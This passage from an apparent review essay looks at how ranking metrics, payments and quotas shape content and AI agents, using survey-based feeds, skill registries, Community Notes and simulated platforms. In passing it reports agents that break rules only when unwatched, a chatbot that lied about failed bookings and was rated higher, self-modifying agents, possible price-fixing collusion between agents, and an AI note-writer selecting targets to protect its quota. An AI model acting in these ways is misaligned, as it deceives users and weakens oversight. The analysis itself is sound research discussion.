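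How well developers control the outcome also depends on who or what scores the agents. *Alignment by Socialization* contrasts environments that reflect human judgement with test environments where an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent finished the task. These test environments don't penalise an agent for breaking a rule to finish, while a platform that monitors its agents can cut off the ones that break rules.

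The size of the advantage also affects how many rule-breaking agents a platform must catch. Suppose that in each round these agents win 5% more work than honest agents, and the platform permanently removes a fraction p of them. Their fitness relative to honest agents is 1.05 × (1 − p), so they decline if the platform catches more than 4.8% of them per round. If breaking the rules doubled their work, it would have to catch more than half. The penalty also favours agents that break rules only when nobody is checking, which reward-seeking models might do.

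Another objection is that AI agents, unlike Tierra's programs, do not copy themselves. Today's agents generally spread because developers release them and customers use them. An agent that served only itself would soon lose its customers, so selection should favour usefulness, much as farmers' choices did in crops and livestock. This is a good reason to doubt that selfishness will spread by default. But customers can judge an agent only by what they notice. The chatbot that lied about failed bookings, for example, got better ratings even though it was less useful.

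Agents are also gaining more control over their own development. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-evolving agent as one that makes lasting changes to itself, guided by some measure of success, and decides when and what to change without human approval for each step. Some such agents already rewrite their own memories, tools or code. This weakens the objection that developers direct variation. It weakens the objection about copying less, because an agent that edits itself still needs someone to supply its computers.

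Selection can also favour cooperation, as it did in most of the Claude populations. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) argues that caring about the future promotes cooperation. These results count against any claim that selection must produce selfish agents, but they concern cooperation among the agents. Vallinder and Hughes point out that agents working for rival companies could cooperate to fix prices, at their customers' expense.

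In the donor game, generous agents did better because others could give less to partners that had been stingy. People can put similar pressure on AI agents as long as they can stop using those that treat them badly. Hendrycks expects it to become harder to stop using agents as they become part of power grids, financial systems and people's private lives.

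## Changing what the metric rewards

A platform that wants to discourage the behaviour its metric favours can change the signal it measures, how that signal determines exposure, what it pays creators, or how much competing items must differ from one another. Some changes patch a single signal. X, for example, decided to ignore predicted replies to posts labelled as bait. Other changes replace the metric. Most field experiments on such changes have followed users for a few weeks or months, and few have followed creators, who may find new tactics to suit the new metric.

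### Survey answers as a signal

A *stated preference* is what people say they want to see, rather than what they click on. Milli and colleagues used the tweets from their audit to simulate a feed based on stated preferences. Each of the 806 users had looked at about 20 tweets from their own feed and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. A "yes" scored 1, indifference 0 and a "no" −1, and the simulated feed showed each user their ten highest-scoring tweets.

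This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, and it contained fewer attacks on political opponents. But nearly all the reduction was in attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and tweets by the other side became rarer. A partisan writer could therefore adapt by attacking opponents in posts that reach only people who agree. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and the feed no longer tilted towards the reader's own side. Nobody used either feed, and engagement ranking had already picked about half of the candidate tweets.

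Meta has tested survey answers in live ranking. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey in which a random sample of viewers rate how well a video matches their interests. Too few people answer to rank every video directly, so a small model learns to predict high ratings, and its prediction becomes one more input to the ranking score. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports that the feed showed more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones.

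Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, tried a different question, which asked how likely viewers were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. They adjusted the ranking as follows:

final score = base score + α, if p > 0.76

final score = base score − β(0.38 − p), if p < 0.38

Here p is the predicted chance of a positive answer, and the platform chooses α and β. Videos with p between the two thresholds keep their original score. In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, but reports of bad content fell by 1.4% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues caution that a test this short does not establish long-run value.

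Neither test measured how creators responded. Asking viewers about coming back could encourage creators to end every video with a cliffhanger, while asking about interests gives them more reason to specialise. Existing tricks may also keep working for a while, because both models predict survey answers partly from predicted engagement. A misleading title that raises expected likes could raise the expected rating too, until enough viewers have rated the video poorly.

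People's stated preferences also change, and few users keep their settings up to date. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that prompts people to reconsider their preferences as they watch. It then removes and inserts videos, and simulates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's own algorithm. In a ten-day trial with only 15 participants, those who were prompted wanted to see 49% of the videos in their feeds, compared with 20% for those who had to start any changes themselves.

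### Evidence that a skill works

Registries of agent skills could replace stars and installs with evidence of whether a skill helped an agent finish a task. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such evidence to decide what goes into a library of skills. After each task, it divides the agent's work into subtasks with one objective each. For each subtask, it records the outcome and whether the skill, the agent's own exploration or the environment was responsible. Only successful subtasks in which the agent learned something reusable can lead to a new skill or a change to an existing one.

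For example, an agent might open a skill for repairing a database, find it irrelevant and solve the problem without it. An install count would still credit the skill, whereas SkillsVote would credit the agent's exploration and might save the solution as a new skill.

Before each task, a separate agent searches the library, reads the full instructions of promising skills and passes a small selection to the working agent. It chooses skills by their relevance to the task rather than ranking them by past success rate, though execution evidence determines which skills the library contains.

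Liu and colleagues tested the system with three OpenAI models on two sets of programming tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. The last column gives the results for a library of about 10,000 published skills that had passed quality checks and came from GitHub repositories with more than 1,000 stars.

| Tasks and model | No skills | Library built during the test | Library built from earlier tasks | Skills from popular repositories |
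|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.2 | 51.1 | 53.7 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 mini | 51.7 | 52.8 | 57.5 | 55.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.5 | 79.8 | 80.7 | 81.2 | 78.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 47.6 | 50.3 | Not tested | 44.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4 mini | 46.9 | 49.5 | Not tested | 48.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 59.6 | Not tested | 56.1 |

Skills from popular repositories made the agent worse in three of the six comparisons, while the libraries built from execution evidence helped every time. However, the evidence-based libraries also came from tasks more like those in the test, so the comparison does not directly test evidence against popularity. A direct test would rank the same skills once by evidence and once by popularity. The gains on SWE-Bench Pro are also uncertain because each setting ran only once.

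Selecting skills before the task also mattered. On the hard Terminal-Bench tasks, an agent given the whole library built during the test gained 3.3 points from tasks where the library helped and lost 6.7 from tasks where it hurt. With selection, the gains and losses were both 6.0 points.

Publishers can't improve a skill's record in this system by inflating its installs. But if a registry used a fixed set of test tasks, they could write skills for those tasks alone. They could also write instructions to appeal to the agent making the selection, much as they now rewrite descriptions.

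### Approval from opposed groups

*Bridging-based ranking* favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree. X uses it for Community Notes, in which volunteers write short notes to correct or explain posts and other volunteers rate them. In simplified form, the algorithm explains each rating as

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

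X's Community Notes algorithm estimates raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, and in practice these viewpoints correspond closely to the political left and right. X shows a note to everyone if its estimated helpfulness is high enough.

Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. Note A appeals to 90% of the left and 10% of the right, and note B appeals to 60% of each. Note A wins a simple vote by 74 to 60. If both sides count equally, B wins by 60% to 50%, because the formula attributes much of A's support to its slant.

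Language models can write notes that do well under this rule. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) published 1,614 AI-written notes on X over three months and compared them with human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes higher on average, though right-leaning raters did so by the smallest margin. Raters also described the AI notes as more neutral and better sourced. But only 13% of the AI notes reached the public, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker point out that AI writers got access to posts later, so their notes had less time to collect ratings.

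In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. A browser extension changed the feeds of 9,386 people, except those in a control group. Across all five rankings, hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades.

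| Ranking | Significant fall in hostility on its own? |
|---|---|
| Favour compassionate, curious or reasoned posts | No |
| The same, and demote insults and outrage | Yes, by 0.042 standard deviations |
| Replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of each party | No |
| Replace political posts with ones that both parties should value | No |
| Add news from credible and politically varied sources | Yes, by 0.044 standard deviations |

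The fourth ranking is the closest to Community Notes, but it used a language model to predict the approval of average Republicans and Democrats instead of counting real votes. Its estimated effect was in the right direction but too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the average effect of the five rankings is weak evidence for this method.

Participants who saw these rankings reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. A platform might therefore be able to reduce hostility without losing much engagement.

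Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, because creators would have a reason to write more constructive posts. That is plausible, but creators could also learn only to sound constructive. If a classifier rewards curiosity, someone can add "I'd love to understand the other side" to an otherwise hostile post. Approval from opponents is harder to fake, although creators could win it by avoiding divisive subjects.

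### A platform of simulated users

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a whole platform to study how a network develops when everyone's feed changes, which an experiment on individual feeds can't show. GPT-4o-mini played 500 users with profiles based on an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from other accounts.

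Without intervention, only about 8% of follows connected users from different political groups. The top tenth of users had more than three-quarters of all followers, and users who were more partisan had slightly more followers. Larooij and Törnberg then tested six changes, running each five times.

| Change | Followers of the most-followed user | Main effect | Drawback or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
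| None | 203 | | |
| Show strangers' newest posts | 56 | Much more equal attention | Extreme users gained influence relative to others |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | Somewhat more equal attention | No less political separation |
| Favour the other party's posts | 188 | Little change | Users still engaged mostly with their own side |
| Favour empathetic and reasoned posts | 168 | Partisanship brought less attention | A few high-scoring posts dominated |
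| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | More follows and reposts | Political separation hardly changed |
| Hide profiles | 192 | Little change | Political separation hardly changed |

Favouring empathetic and reasoned posts reduced political separation the most, but it raised the share of follows between groups only from about 8% to 13%. No change solved all three problems. Larooij and Törnberg argue that the problems have more fundamental causes than ranking. People repost what provokes them, and reposts introduce their followers to new accounts, so the network grows around provocative users.

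They also write that these problems arose without recommendation algorithms, but half of the posts in the original feed were chosen for their popularity. The chronological version is a better test of that claim. Political separation persisted there, so popularity ranking can't have been its only cause in the simulation. Much of the inequality disappeared, however, so ranking contributed to it.

Simulated users may also behave too much like stereotypes. A model that plays a Republican may follow other Republicans more consistently than a real Republican would, and this alone could split the network by party. Two other language models produced the same general patterns in the original version, but they may share the same stereotypes. The simulation also left out whether people would enjoy the platform enough to stay.

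Comparisons with real people give simulated results some support. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) used 13,835 simulated users to test three ways of getting people to engage with news. For one of them, adding news posts to the feed, the results were in the same direction as those of a comparable experiment with people. This supports using simulations to choose which ideas to test first, but it is weaker support for their predictions about how a network grows over thousands of steps.

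Larooij and Törnberg's simulation also gave users no reward for being reposted. It therefore tested how an audience and its network respond to a new ranking, but not how ambitious creators would try to exploit it.

### Views for unproven posts

A new post has no record, so a platform that ranks only by past results may never discover that people like it. Exploration gives such posts some views anyway, but a few views are not enough. If 10% of viewers would like a post, it has a 35% chance of getting no likes from its first ten viewers, but only a 0.5% chance of getting none from its first 50.

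Extra views can also lead people to post more, as in the experiment with small creators described earlier. Yao and colleagues cite another field experiment, on a large video-sharing network, in which recommending popular videos increased viewing but could reduce production. They also report that groups of Instagram creators posted more when the platform sent them more traffic. But sending more traffic to popular creators often made less prominent ones less active. Only theory and simulations support their own method for adjusting exploration.

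Creators could adapt to exploration by flooding the platform with posts. If every new post gets 50 trial views, someone who uploads 100 AI-made videos gets 5,000 views before anyone has judged their quality. A platform could give the trial views to each creator instead of each post, but people could then open more accounts. Hard limits on new accounts, like those Moltbook set for new agents, would slow this down but wouldn't improve the videos.

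### Payments and quotas

Paying more for better content can leave some users with nothing. In a 2023 theoretical paper, Fan Yao and colleagues proved that a broad class of such payment schemes can lose a fixed share of the benefit users could have had.

Like the two gardening sites described earlier, creators may all choose the most popular subject. Suppose two equally good creators can each make videos about cooking, which 600 people want, or chess, which 200 people want. Each viewer needs only one video. The platform pays $1 per viewer and splits it between the creators who serve that viewer, in proportion to quality. Both creators choose cooking and earn $300 each, because chess would pay only $200. A creator who made better cooking videos would earn a larger share, but chess fans would still have nothing to watch.

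The platform could instead pay each creator for the benefit that would disappear without them. A second cooking video of equal quality adds nothing, so one creator switches to chess and earns $200. All 800 viewers then get something they want. But if a rival copies the cooking video, both creators earn nothing for it, because viewers would still have one version if either disappeared. The platform would have to identify who published first, and imitators would try to disguise their copies.

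Rewards need not be money. X allows AI systems to propose Community Notes and rewards good ones with permission to publish more. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, give the formula:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all rated notes

The denominator of the hit rate includes notes on which raters have not reached agreement. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can publish 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can publish 500.

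Suppose an AI writer finds 100 misleading posts. On 40 of them, each note has a 30% chance of a helpful verdict and a 5% chance of an unhelpful one. The other 60 are harder, and each verdict has a 10% chance.

| Strategy | Notes written | Helpful | Unhelpful | Hit rate | Daily quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write about every post | 100 | 18 | 8 | 10% | 50 |
| Write only about the easier posts | 40 | 12 | 2 | 25% | 500 |

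If X rewarded the number of helpful notes, a writer who wrote about everything would beat a selective writer by 18 to 12. Rewarding the hit rate favours picking easy posts instead. With enough easy posts, a selective writer could produce up to 150 helpful notes a day, compared with nine for one who writes about everything, so the public may see many more good notes. But harder posts would get less attention, even though notes on them are sometimes helpful.

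The largest AI writer on X, the Community Writer built by X's own team, does choose its targets. It predicts which posts are likely to receive a helpful note, skips some that too few people will see, and deletes notes that are doing badly. Notes with fewer than ten ratings and no verdict do not count towards the hit rate, so early deletion may also protect a writer's quota. Miller and colleagues defend this selectivity as a way to save volunteers' time. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 52% of the helpful notes while using 22% of the ratings. People still fill some of the gaps, since 30% of posts with helpful notes had only human ones.

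### Variety among the competitors

When one system writes half of the successful notes, its blind spots can become the platform's. The same concern applies to search results that all imitate the top page. *Diversity-aware ranking* tries to prevent this by penalising pages that resemble others on the list. A common version fills the list from the top and gives each remaining page the score

score = relevance − λ × similarity to the closest page already chosen

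where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the first page is about planting tomatoes and λ is 0.3. A near-copy with a relevance of 0.89 and a similarity of 0.95 scores 0.61. A page about storing tomatoes, with a relevance of 0.70 and a similarity of 0.20, scores 0.64 and takes second place.

The penalty gives authors a reason to cover neglected topics only if second place is worth having. The first page on the list faces no penalty, so an author who needs to be first may still copy the current top page and try to improve it slightly. Others could reword a copy until the similarity measure no longer detects it. Diversity-aware ranking can also make the competition less stable, as the study of search contests mentioned earlier found. Nachimovsky and colleagues call it an open challenge to design a ranking that gives good results today and keeps the collection of pages healthy in the long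 run.

A platform could try to control authors directly. Telling AI authors not to copy made their pages more distinct but, in most rounds, slightly worse. Search engines could also try to identify edits made only to gain rank. Nachimovsky and colleagues propose discouraging such edits without penalising ordinary updates, but the two are hard to tell apart because authors now use the same language models for both.

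Another option is to vary the rankings instead of the pages. Nachimovsky and colleagues suggest that an AI agent searching on a user's behalf could consult several ranking systems and combine their results. An author would then gain less by tuning a page to one system, but only if the systems rewarded different things. In the search contests, training on one ranking function sometimes carried over to others.
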